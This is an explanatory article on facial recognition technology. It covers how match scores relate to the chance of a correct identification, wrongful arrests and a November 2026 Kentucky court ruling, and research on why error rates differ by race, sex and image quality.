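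Controlled experiments support parts of this account. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology blurred probe images or reduced their resolution, then searched for them in galleries of good, ID-style photographs. For each probe, they compared its score for the right person with its highest score for anyone else. More blur or lower resolution significantly raised the false positive identification rate. The researchers warned that accuracy can collapse when a surveillance-quality probe is searched against a gallery of ID photographs.

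In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution of computer-generated faces and ran one-to-many searches with a freely available system trained with the ArcFace loss. Missed matches became more common as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution, but false positives peaked near the original image quality.

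The apparent conflict between the two findings on false positives could come from how a system reports its results. When a system reports only scores above a fixed threshold, a bad image can reduce false matches by lowering all the scores, as a mask on one of two pictures did in NIST's tests. Criminal investigators in the United States commonly look at the top candidates whatever their scores, and a bad image then makes it more likely that none of them is the person pictured.

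Cuellar and her colleagues also concluded that, even with the worst images, the software was far more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, and that police should consider it a valuable tool if they validate and regulate it. This is a fair point about the software, but error rates measured on generated faces cannot be applied to police work, because those faces do not age and were not recorded by real cameras. Real images also combine faults. The McDonald's picture had low resolution, shadow and an awkward angle, much like the Boston Marathon photograph on which every algorithm failed.

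### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance of guilt

The percentage in Dillon's case was a similarity score on a scale that the software's developer chose. To convert it into the probability that the match was correct, police would need to know how often pictures of two different people score that high, how many pictures the system searched, and how likely it was that the culprit's picture was among them.

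Suppose that 90% of genuine pairs reach a score of 93, and only one in a million pairs of strangers does. In a gallery of 38.5 million images, about 38 strangers would reach it. If the culprit also has a picture in the gallery, any one person with that score has about a 2% chance of being the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the chance is zero. With a stricter system, in which only one in 100 million pairs of strangers reaches 93, the chance would be about 70% if police knew that the culprit was in the gallery, and about 54% if there was an even chance that he was. The probability that a "93% match" is correct therefore depends on the system and on how likely the culprit is to be in the gallery. All these figures are chances that the two pictures show the same person, not that the person committed a crime.

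The rest of the candidate list would have helped the investigator judge the match, because a candidate at 93 deserves more attention if the next one scored 70 than if ten others scored 92. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many candidates the search returned or what the others scored, and they found no sign that the investigator asked.

### What reviewers and witnesses can add

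Police forces rely on human review to catch such errors. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this task. Participants looked for a person in lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large database of passport photographs. Some lists did not include the person. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specially trained facial examiners had an error rate 20 percentage points lower, which is consistent with the average of about 30% that Dillon's lawyers cite for professional examiners.

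The reviewers had passport photographs, which are far better images than a video frame from a parking lot. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on difficult cases, where people may be unable to correct them.

Knowing the software's answer also affects the reviewer. For *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw a label with an earlier decision about whether the faces matched. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they believed the decision came from a computer or another person. They could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as before, but the labels changed how much similarity they required to call a pair a match. A "same person" label therefore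 made them accept more pairs of strangers. Detectives might be more careful than these volunteers, or less careful when a victim is waiting for an arrest. The experiment did not test percentages, but an email reporting a "93% match" gives its reader a similar prior answer.

A photo line-up is a less independent check than it appears, because the software's result shapes it even when the witness has not seen that result. Police place the candidate's picture among "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent who resemble the candidate. The software returned the candidate because he resembles the culprit, so even if he is innocent, he is probably the person in the line-up who looks most like the man the witness saw. The ACLU argues that the witness then repeats the software's error. In an earlier brief, for the case of a woman arrested in Detroit, the ACLU (2024) called an identification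 based solely on a facial recognition search inherently suggestive.

A witness's pick from a line-up is much weaker evidence if an innocent suspect would look like the culprit, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit in 60% of line-ups that include him, and picks an ordinary innocent suspect in 5%. A pick is then twelve times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises a 10% probability of guilt to 57%. Now suppose the witness picks an innocent lookalike in 40% of line-ups. A pick is then only one and a half times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the same 10% to 14%. An officer who treats the second pick like the first will greatly overestimate the probability of guilt.

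Choosing lineup fillers who resemble the man in the footage, rather than the candidate, would reduce the problem. Evidence unrelated to appearance avoids it. Dillon's lawyers suggest that police could have requested the restaurant's mobile ordering records, since the suspect seemed to have ordered through an app, or looked for better pictures of the "regular customer" in older footage.

### How many cases there are

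In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches. In more than half of them, including Dillon's and Richardson's, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* gives the number as over a dozen. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March 2026. Newer cases do not fully explain the difference between its count and the ACLU's, because at least eleven of the arrests on the ACLU's list were public by the end of that month. The total depends on which cases each organisation has found and how strictly it judges whether a false match caused the arrest.

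A lawsuit against the police in Reno, Nevada, alleges a much larger number of arrests based on face matches. The plaintiff claims that thousands were unlawful, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. This claim is unproven, and it covers more than misidentifications, because an arrest can be unlawful for lack of probable cause even if the software found the right person.

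All counts of these wrongful arrests are minimums, because cases can take years to become public. Police in Maryland had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become known. Some people may never learn that a face search led police to them, because officers do not always mention the search in court papers.

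Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches, or at least the number of arrests that followed them, and nobody has published either figure for the whole country. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests after face searches in their first five years with the technology. Given so many arrests, 15 known errors could mean that wrongful arrests are very rare or that most remain hidden.

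### The Kentucky ruling of November 2026

The ACLU's complaint does not name Alain Vizcay Osorio's case. The picture that led to him was good, unlike the probe in Dillon's case. In August 2024 a man with a fake Texas driving licence tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and the security cameras recorded his face unobstructed. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, reports that the software linked the picture to a mugshot of Osorio and to a photograph on a Facebook profile under another name. The detective concluded that the profile was also Osorio's, but the reasons are not in the record. Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair but differed in head shape, haircut, features and complexion.

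The detective wrote in his warrant application that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Osorio sued the detective, who denies wrongdoing and asked the court to end the case at an early stage.

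On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the wrongful-arrest lawsuit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as writing that the US constitution does not allow an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A warrant normally protects an officer from such a lawsuit, but not if the officer obtained it by knowingly or recklessly making false or misleading statements and the remaining facts would not have justified it. Meredith found that nothing in the warrant application except the match connected Osorio with the bank. Under the police department's own policy, a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

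The detective also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from personal liability unless they have violated a clearly established right. He argued that Osorio had cited no earlier decision against relying on facial recognition alone. Meredith replied that earlier decisions already forbade arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that the violation was obvious in any case. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by and then requests a warrant based on his "investigative tools". Facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, he wrote, but trusting either without question is not very different in principle.

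At this stage, Meredith had to accept Osorio's allegations as true, and the detective may still win immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it comes from a single district judge. In *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, the ACLU of Ohio accused another detective of concealing a face search. An Ohio appeals court reversed an order excluding the evidence in that case in September 2025.

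Meredith also did not have to decide how much corroboration is enough. In Dillon's and Richardson's cases, police can cite a witness who picked the same man as the software. Detroit and Indiana already forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up, but a court that treats the line-up as independent evidence could find that it corroborated the match.

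## Why error rates differ between groups of people

NIST and the National Physical Laboratory measured large differences in error rates between groups, but neither established what causes them. Other researchers have tested five explanations: unbalanced training data, dark photographs, hair and make-up that hide part of the face, the similarity of faces within a group, and the systems' reliance on coarse or fine detail. Most explanations fit one kind of error, either false matches or missed matches, better than the other.

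### Missed matches and false matches

Much of the public debate began with *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that guesses a person's sex from a single photograph. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) recounts that one product was wrong for 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and that news reports generally treated this as a result about face recognition, which is a different task. A photograph that causes an error in one task can even make some errors in the other less likely. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which photographs that misled a sex classifier were more likely to cause missed matches but less likely to cause false ones.

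One group can have more false matches while another has more missed matches. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (K. S, Vangara and colleagues, 2019) tested four algorithms on MORPH, a collection of American mugshots with controlled lighting. With the same threshold for both groups, African Americans had more false matches than white people but fewer missed matches. This would happen if African Americans' similarity scores were somewhat higher, both for pictures of the same person and for pictures of different people. For one algorithm, the gap between same-person and different-person scores was about the same in both groups, so a higher threshold for African Americans would have roughly equalised both error rates.

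Women's scores differ from men's in another way. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, K.S. and colleagues, 2020) found that pictures of two different women tend to get higher scores than pictures of two different men, while two pictures of the same woman tend to get lower scores than two of the same man. No threshold can correct both problems, because raising it for women reduces their false matches but adds to their missed ones. The gap persisted when the comparison included only neutral expressions, only level camera angles, or only uncovered foreheads.

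### Unbalanced training data

The most common explanation is that the network was trained on too few faces from some groups. *Frequency Matters* (Huber, Boutros and Damer, 2025) tested part of this explanation by training the same kind of network five times. One network was trained on 1.2 million images of 28,000 people, divided equally between four ethnic groups. Each of the other four was trained on the same collection with a different group left out. The researchers then tested every network on 6,000 pairs of photographs per group. Half the pairs showed the same person twice, and half showed two different people from the same group.

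| Group tested | Accuracy after training on all four groups | Accuracy after training without this group |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| White | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% |

Leaving African faces out of the training set nearly tripled the error rate on African pairs, from 7.1% to 19.7%. Accuracy for the groups that remained always fell by less than one percentage point, so the smaller number of training images cannot explain much of the increase. Leaving a group out of training therefore does cause errors on that group, but the size of the effect varied greatly between groups. A network trained without white faces was still more accurate on white pairs than the network trained without African faces was on African pairs.

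A network trained on equal numbers of images of African, Asian, Indian and white faces still made 1.6 times as many errors on African pairs as on white ones. This may be partly because the images of some groups are more informative than those of others. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Asian and Indian faces consistently appear larger than the others in this training collection.

The results for sex are similar. Albiero and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by members of their group, who trained networks on five mixtures of men and women, from all men to all women. An even mixture did not equalise accuracy between the sexes. The mixture with 75% women gave the smallest gap, but generally not the best accuracy for women, for men, or on average.

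The evidence for commercial systems is indirect because vendors keep their training data secret. A 2011 study cited by the Federation of American Scientists found that Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. NIST's later result for some Chinese developers fits this pattern. A buyer who knew that a group was missing from the training set could expect more errors for that group on new photographs. The experiment by Huber and colleagues gives little help in estimating how many more, because the drop ranged from 4 to 13 points.

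### Dark photographs

Work at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that tests biometric systems for the US Department of Homeland Security, supports NIST's explanation for missed matches, that bad exposure hides detail in dark or very fair skin. Sirotin (2021) summarised tests in which he and his colleagues combined one commercial algorithm with 11 camera systems. The lighter a person's face, the higher the similarity scores between images of that person, and lightness predicted those scores better than race did. How much lightness mattered depended on the camera system. Since the algorithm was always the same, that variation points to the cameras and their lighting.

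These are correlations, because nobody photographed the same face at several exposures and compared the scores. Lightness also correlates with other features that differ between groups. Operators can still use the result to check their cameras, because a camera that produces dark images of some customers will probably fail to recognize more of them. The result does not explain false matches, whose rates differ between groups even in well-lit portraits.

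### Hair, beards and make-up

Long hair often covers the ears and the sides of the face. Albiero and Bowyer (2020) reported in *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* that women had more missed matches than men, but fewer once the test images of both showed equal amounts of face.

Albiero and colleagues repeated the work on a larger scale, using about 127,000 MORPH mugshots of white and African American people and about 117,000 web photographs of Asian celebrities. They tested three algorithms: ArcFace, a second trained on equal numbers of women and men, and a commercial product that ranked near the top of NIST's tests in 2020.

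Software first labelled each pixel as face or as something else, such as hair, neck or clothing. In the mugshots, the face typically filled 25% to 45% of a woman's picture and 45% to 70% of a man's. Hairstyle and women's smaller average face size each explain part of this difference. The researchers then blanked out, in both women's and men's pictures, every pixel position that showed face in fewer than 10% of the women's pictures. They paired each woman's picture with the man's picture whose visible face area overlapped most with hers. This left 4,730 pictures each of white women and white men, and larger sets for the other two groups.

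On the mugshots, women's false non-match rate was now the same as men's or slightly lower. On the celebrity photographs, the gap narrowed but remained. Balancing the number of pictures with make-up further improved the results for white women in the mugshots and narrowed the celebrity gap again. The algorithms had not changed, so these improvements came entirely from the choice and masking of test images. However, women still had more false matches than men on the mugshots.

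Sirotin reports similar evidence from the commercial algorithm in Maryland. Pairs of pictures of the same man scored higher than pairs of pictures of the same woman when the two pictures were taken on different days, but not when they were taken on the same day. Hair and make-up change far more between days than within one, although the study did not test whether they caused the difference.

Beards and baldness may explain the remaining gap in false matches between women and men, a possibility the earlier studies had not considered. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) used software to detect facial hair and found it in 70% of the mugshots of white men and 90% of those of African American men. Photos of two different men get lower similarity scores on average when only one of the men has a beard or only one is bald. These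 differences make men easier to tell apart, and few women have beards or are bald.

The researchers removed all pictures showing facial hair or baldness, then matched women's and men's pictures by the shape and position of the hair. They used standard deviations to measure the gap between women's and men's scores for pairs of strangers.

| Algorithm | Test images | Gap before balancing | Gap after balancing |
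|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | White mugshots | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| ArcFace | African American mugshots | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| ArcFace | White volunteers | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Trained on equal numbers | White mugshots | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Trained on equal numbers | African American mugshots | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Trained on equal numbers | White volunteers | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Small differences in average similarity scores can cause large differences in false match rates, because only the highest-scoring pairs of strangers reach the threshold. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and men have a false match rate of one in 10,000. If women's average score is 0.51 standard deviations higher, their false match rate is 6.6 times as high. If it is 0.13 higher, their rate is still 1.7 times as high, so even a gap of 0.1 can matter.

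The balanced sets were small, with 684 white and 2,127 African American mugshots of each sex. To check whether the gaps had shrunk by chance, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of the same size. The evidence for African Americans is very strong, because ArcFace's gap in the random sets averaged 0.50 and varied by only about 0.02. For white mugshots, the balanced result is only 1.7 standard deviations from the random average. The researchers considered any difference of more than one standard deviation very unlikely to be chance, but chance alone produces one that large about a third of the time. They also warned that some figures for genuine pairs may be unreliable because few such pairs remained.

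The Notre Dame researchers chose pictures that were already alike; they did not have anyone shave a beard or cut their hair and then compare the scores. Men without beards may therefore differ from bearded men in age or in other ways. Only the visible-face experiment included a commercial algorithm. The two explanations predict that someone whose hair covers much of the face in one picture should have more missed matches, and that clean-shaven men should have more false matches with one another than men in general. The studies did not test these predictions on new photographs.

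### Similarity within a group

Face recognition algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers of the same sex and race than to other pairs of strangers, an effect that researchers at the Maryland Test Facility call broad homogeneity. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), by Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, compared pictures of 333 people from 11 commercial camera systems with older pictures of the same people. It used five commercial face algorithms and, as a control, a commercial algorithm that recognises the iris, the coloured part of the eye. All five face algorithms showed the effect but the iris algorithm did not, which makes sense if iris texture forms largely by chance during development while face shape is strongly hereditary.

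To measure the size of the effect, the researchers calculated the average score for each pair of the 333 people. They then used principal component analysis, which splits the variation in these averages into separate patterns, starting with the largest. For each pattern, they checked whether people of the same sex and race lay closer together than expected by chance. This grouping accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in the face scores, ranging from 6% to 14% across algorithms. It accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the iris algorithm's scores.

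Even ten per cent has a large effect on which strangers reach the threshold. *Feature Vector Clustering* (Vemury, Howard and Sirotin, 2022) reports that 80% of false matches were between people of the same race and sex. In a test with four groups of equal size, only 25% of random pairs would come from the same group, so an 80% share would mean that these pairs produced false matches about 12 times as often as other pairs. Most of the variation in scores has nothing to do with race or sex, however, so knowing a person's race and sex does little to predict which particular stranger the software will confuse them with.

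Vemury and colleagues warn that a false match rate measured on random pairs can make a system look more secure than it is, since a thief who wants to use a stolen driving licence will choose one with a similar face. By some estimates, they write, a rate of 1 in 1,000 for random pairs could be as high as 1 in 10 within a group. The groups would have to be much narrower than the four in the example, because if the two people share a group in a quarter of all pairs, the average rate within groups can be at most four times the overall rate, even if every false match is between people in the same group.

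The effect can also put two groups at different risk when the algorithm is equally accurate for both. Suppose a hypothetical watchlist has 100,000 people, 80% from group A and 20% from group B, and the false match rate is one in a million within each group and one in 12 million between them. An innocent person from group A who is checked against the list has a 7.8% chance of a false alert, compared with 2.6% for one from group B. If police records contain a disproportionate number of people from one group, its innocent members face a higher risk for that reason alone.

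Broad homogeneity explains why false matches mostly happen within groups, but not why they are more common in some groups than in others. Albiero and colleagues suggested that women's faces are inherently more alike than men's. They took one embedding per person and repeatedly merged the closest ones into clusters, and women's embeddings formed clusters at shorter distances. But close embeddings get high similarity scores, so the clustering is another measure of women's higher false match rate and does not show that faces themselves are the cause. The pictures still included bearded men, and the later hair study suggests that beards account for much of the difference.

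The Maryland researchers, Howard and colleagues, went beyond correlation by removing the grouped patterns from the commercial algorithms' tables of scores. Scores for strangers from the same group then stood out less, but the scores for genuine pairs and strangers also moved closer together. The researchers called the loss of accuracy modest, but their measure of separation ranged from 6.90 to 18.17 before the change and, as printed, from 2.70 to 5.22 after it. Unless one of these numbers is a misprint, the loss was considerable.

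Two years later, Vemury and colleagues applied the idea to embeddings. The researchers used two freely available ArcFace networks, because vendors do not usually reveal how their templates work. They found the directions in the embedding space along which people of the same race and sex clustered, and removed those directions from every embedding. Five different measures of fairness improved for both networks, including on people whose pictures were not used to find the directions. This is good evidence that the clustering contributes to unequal false match rates, and that what researchers learn from one set of people applies to others. However, the test on new people was small: with 36,864 comparisons and a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, it would have included only about 37 false matches. The benefit for human reviewers was mixed. Some candidate lists became more varied, but in others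 one set of similar-looking people replaced another.

### Coarse and fine detail

Any photograph can be split into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry the coarse pattern of light and dark, such as the outline of the head, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as the edges of the eyelids. Huber and colleagues measured how much a network depends on each by deleting one band of frequencies at a time from both pictures being compared and recording how much the similarity score changed. They examined five networks they had trained for the study and two existing ones, AdaFace and ElasticFace-Cos.

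Every network relied most on low frequencies for every group, but nearly all relied on them more for African faces than for others. High frequencies usually mattered more for Asian faces than for others. When the researchers left African faces out of the training data, the network relied even more on low frequencies for those faces. They concluded that networks use different frequencies for different ethnic groups and that the differences tend to grow as a network becomes more biased.

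Their own results make it doubtful that this dependence causes the errors. AdaFace reversed the usual pattern, relying more on high frequencies for African faces than for other groups. Yet it was 7.5 points less accurate on African pairs than on white ones, the same gap as ElasticFace-Cos, which followed the usual pattern. In the network trained on equal numbers, African and Asian faces showed opposite patterns, but accuracy was lower for both than for white faces. So neither reliance on coarse detail nor reliance on fine detail is consistently associated with more errors.

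Huber and colleagues changed the training data, which altered both the network's errors and its use of frequencies. They did not change the use of frequencies alone to see whether the errors would change too. Deleting a frequency band also produces images unlike any the network was trained on, which may itself change the scores. The researchers tested no commercial systems and did not try to predict which pairs a network would get wrong. They leave to future work whether evening out the use of frequencies would reduce bias.

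### Attempts to remove the differences

Researchers who want to reduce racial differences usually change the network's design or how training images are selected, according to *Rethinking Common Assumptions To Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition* (Gwilliam, 2021). *Face Recognition Too Bias or Not Too Bias* (Robinson, 2020) instead proposed a different threshold for each group, with software detecting each person's sex and ethnicity. This gave more balanced results and higher accuracy on the paper's test data. It could work well where all of a group's scores are shifted in the same direction, as with African Americans in one of the algorithms tested on MORPH. For women, whose scores for same-person and different-person pairs lie closer together, it would reduce one type of error by increasing the other. The system would also apply the wrong threshold to anyone the software misclassified.

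Commercial developers have made uneven progress. In its 2026 review, the Federation of American Scientists examined the 20 most accurate one-to-one algorithms in NIST's March 2025 data. Eight companies had submitted at least four versions. Some greatly reduced the ratio between groups' false match rates within two or three years, while for others the ratio stayed the same or grew, even as their total number of errors fell. The reductions suggest that much of the difference is avoidable, though the companies that achieved them have not published what they changed.

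The remaining differences are large. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the false match rate was on average 23 times as high for people born in West Africa as for those born in Eastern Europe. It was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. With the most accurate algorithm, about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65 was a false match, compared with about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

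Some of the difference may come from the test data. The Federation of American Scientists points out that narrow groups contain few people, which makes extreme ratios unreliable, and that cameras differ between countries. Visa photographs can also carry the wrong name. If two pictures of one woman are filed under different names, an algorithm that correctly matches them is marked as making a false match, and such filing mistakes may be more common in some countries. According to the review, Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, says his company finds in practice that error rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. The review gives no data for this figure, so readers cannot tell whether the company's software is fairer, its photographs are better or it counts errors differently.

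## Experiments that change a face to find what a network uses

Much of the evidence about hair, beards and lighting comes from comparing photographs of different people, who may also differ in ways that nobody measured. Other experiments alter one property of the face in a single photograph and measure how much the network's output changes. Researchers have changed the apparent sex of faces, moved the eyes apart, covered the eyebrows and blurred pictures in small steps. Some changes that are obvious to people barely affected the software, but a blink made some algorithms much less accurate.

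### How the experiments work

To test whether a network depends on the distance between the eyes, a researcher can edit a photograph to move the eyes slightly farther apart, leaving the rest of the face unchanged. The network then computes an embedding for each version. Researchers usually measure the difference between the embeddings as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. A value of zero means that the edit had no effect. The researcher can also compare both versions with another photograph of the same person and record how far the similarity score falls.

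A lower score causes a missed match only if it falls below the system's threshold. If the threshold is 0.60 and the edit lowers a score from 0.80 to 0.72, the system still reports a match. The same drop of 0.08 would lower a score of 0.65 to 0.57, and the system would miss the match.

Unlike a correlation, these experiments can show that a network depends on a property. In the Maryland tests, for instance, people with lighter faces may also have differed from the others in hair or age. If a researcher lightens one picture and changes nothing else, differences in hair or age cannot explain a change in the score.

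Editing software may change more of a face than the researcher intended, or leave smooth patches and seams that affect the network. The edited face may also look unlike anything in the training set, so the result may not apply to ordinary photographs. Different properties are hard to compare, because nobody can say how many years of ageing equal a given change in hairstyle. Specially crafted noise can also change a network's result, even when people cannot see it.

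### Faces changed to another sex or race

In July and August 2019, Hancock, Somai and Mileva tested six commercial systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's (*Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, 2020). They used two photographs of each of 302 people and altered one of the two. To change a man's apparent sex, they added to his picture 120% of the difference between an average male face and an average female face. A man whose nose was wide for a man got a nose that was wide for a woman, so the new face kept most of what set him apart from other men. To change apparent race, they used the difference between average white and average African American faces.

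The table shows how often each system still matched the altered picture to the untouched one at the threshold its maker recommended. The accuracy column, based on 700 ordinary pairs, gives the chance that a pair showing the same person scores higher than a pair showing two different people.

| System | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Men made to look female | Women made to look male | Men made to look African American | Women made to look African American |
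|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 100% | 99.2% | 76.4% | 43.9% |
| 4 | 99.79% | 98.8% | 91.7% | 31.1% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 99.74% | 100% | 98.5% | 55.8% | 44.7% |
| 6 | 98.59% | 99.4% | 97.0% | 31.8% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 98.24% | 93.5% | 88.6% | 19.4% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 98.23% | 42.9% | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Changing a face's sex had little effect on five of the six systems. Changing its race had a much larger effect, although system 1 still matched three quarters of the men.

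Hancock and colleagues stress that the most accurate system also matched the most altered faces, but there were only six systems and the link is weak. System 4 was almost as accurate as system 1 but matched fewer than half as many of the faces altered for race. Thresholds also explain part of the pattern. System 5 rejected most of the altered faces, but it also rejected about two thirds of the genuine pairs in one of the ordinary tests, so its threshold was strict for unaltered faces too. System 1 is better evidence, because it accepted the altered faces while correctly rejecting at least 95% of the different-person pairs in every ordinary test.

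These matches may not be errors, since both pictures come from the same person. But a human reviewer who saw a man in one and a woman in the other would immediately reject the match.

This result and the finding that most false matches are between people of the same race and sex can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Two photographs of one person usually score well above the threshold, so a change of apparent sex can lower the score without causing a rejection. Photographs of two strangers rarely score near the threshold, but even a slightly higher average score leads to many more false matches.

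The experiment also shows that an edit can change more than one property. One of the six products, Kairos, could classify faces by sex and race, and the researchers used it to check their pictures. It classed 124 of the 132 women as female before the change of race, but only 27 afterwards. The change of race therefore also made the women look more masculine, which may be one reason the systems matched fewer women than men. The change of sex did not fully work for the men, some of whom had beards, and Kairos still classed 41 of the 170 as male. These results describe products from 2019 and may not apply to current ones.

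### Degrading a picture until matching fails

In psychophysics, psychologists study human vision by making pictures harder to recognise in small steps and noting where people begin to fail. Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues applied this method to five algorithms in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* (2018). For each algorithm, they first removed anyone it failed to recognise or confused with somebody else in unaltered pictures, so that any later failure had to come from the alteration. They then blurred the pictures, covered part of them, changed their contrast or added noise, in 200 steps for each kind of alteration. At each step, they had the algorithm match the altered pictures to the originals and recorded the share of correct matches. The resulting curve shows how much alteration an algorithm tolerates and whether its accuracy falls gradually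 or suddenly.

The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark on which the best algorithms already made almost no errors. Two of the algorithms tested, FaceNet and OpenFace, were public versions of the same Google design. FaceNet scored higher on the benchmark (99.2% against 92.9%), but it failed well before OpenFace on most kinds of damage. OpenBR, an older program that used hand-designed features, withstood the damage better than either in most experiments.

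The researchers think the training pictures are the most likely reason. FaceNet's developers had filtered its training pictures with software that locates facial landmarks. This removed difficult pictures, such as silhouettes and partly covered faces, so the network had little chance to learn from them. But FaceNet and OpenFace also differed in architecture and in how they aligned faces, and nobody tested these differences separately.

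To test facial expressions, the group used computer-generated 3D faces, whose expressions it could change without affecting anything else. Closing the eyes sharply reduced the accuracy of three algorithms and had no effect on the other two. An operator who had tested only one of the two unaffected algorithms would not have known that closed eyes could cause failures.

These algorithms are now obsolete, but NIST's 2020 tests with face masks also showed that good results on ordinary photographs can hide a weakness. The 2018 curves are also limited because each covers only one kind of damage, while real images often combine several. In addition, the experiment began with easy pictures, on which four of the five algorithms made no errors.

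### Eyebrows, spacing and skin texture

In *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ranked the parts of the face by covering them one at a time. They trained a network on three different sets of 512 people, then tested it on new pictures of the same people with a small area blanked out. Average accuracy was 86.5% when nothing was covered. It fell by 43 percentage points with the eyebrows covered, 30 with the eyes, 20 with the mouth and 15 with the nose. The order was the same for all three sets. Covering the eyebrows caused the largest drop even though the blank area was only about 3% of the picture, half as large as the others. Blurring the eyebrows instead showed that their fine detail mattered less than their presence.

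The result fits Microsoft's warning about fringes that cover the eyebrows, and earlier experiments with people found eyebrows surprisingly important. However, a face with a blank rectangle over the eyebrows does not look like a face without eyebrows, and the network's training images included no such rectangles. NIST's tests showed that even the colour of a covering can matter, so filling the rectangle differently might have produced different numbers. The network also had an easier task than a real system, because it only had to choose among 512 known people.

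Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, compared how changing the parts of a face and changing the distances between them affect a network's embeddings. They edited portraits of 48 women. In some versions they replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. In others they moved the original eyes closer together or further apart, or the original mouth up or down. They measured how far apart opposite versions of a face, such as one with wide-set eyes and one with close-set eyes, lay in the embeddings of two networks with very different designs.

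Changing the spacing between features moved the embeddings further than replacing the eyes or mouth did, and moving the mouth had the largest effect. The two networks gave similar results for which pairs of pictures differed most, with a correlation of 0.92.

The spacing edits had also changed the pictures themselves more than the feature exchanges had, so the researchers calculated the same distances from the raw pixels. The distance for exchanged features was about the same in the pixels as in the embeddings, but the distance for spacing was larger in the embeddings, which suggests that the networks amplify differences in spacing.

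The ranking still depends on the size of the edits. The experimenters set no fixed limit and moved the eyes or mouth until they could just notice a difference. Smaller shifts might have had less effect than a new mouth. If the software aligned each picture by the eyes and mouth, moving them would also have changed the position or size of the rest of the face.

An earlier experiment suggests a different conclusion. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) trained a ten-layer network to identify 2,000 computer-generated people, then distorted the faces of two of them. Moderate random changes to the 3D face shape caused no errors, while changes of the same relative size to the skin texture reduced accuracy by about 55%. Even when they distorted the shape until the faces looked grotesque, the network gave the original identity in 97% of cases for one person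 and 94% for the other.

The different tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the network chose the right person from a list of 2,000. So a grotesque face only had to resemble the right person more than the other 1,999, and its embedding may have moved a long way without changing the answer. The generated skin textures may also have been distinctive enough to identify people on their own, in which case the network could have succeeded with little use of shape.

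### What an embedding keeps besides identity

Developers train networks to recognise people, but the networks' embeddings also contain other information. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), Parde, Hill and colleagues ran 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people through one network. A simple formula applied to the 512 numbers in each embedding could predict the person's sex with 91.1% accuracy and the sideways angle of the head to within about 7 degrees.

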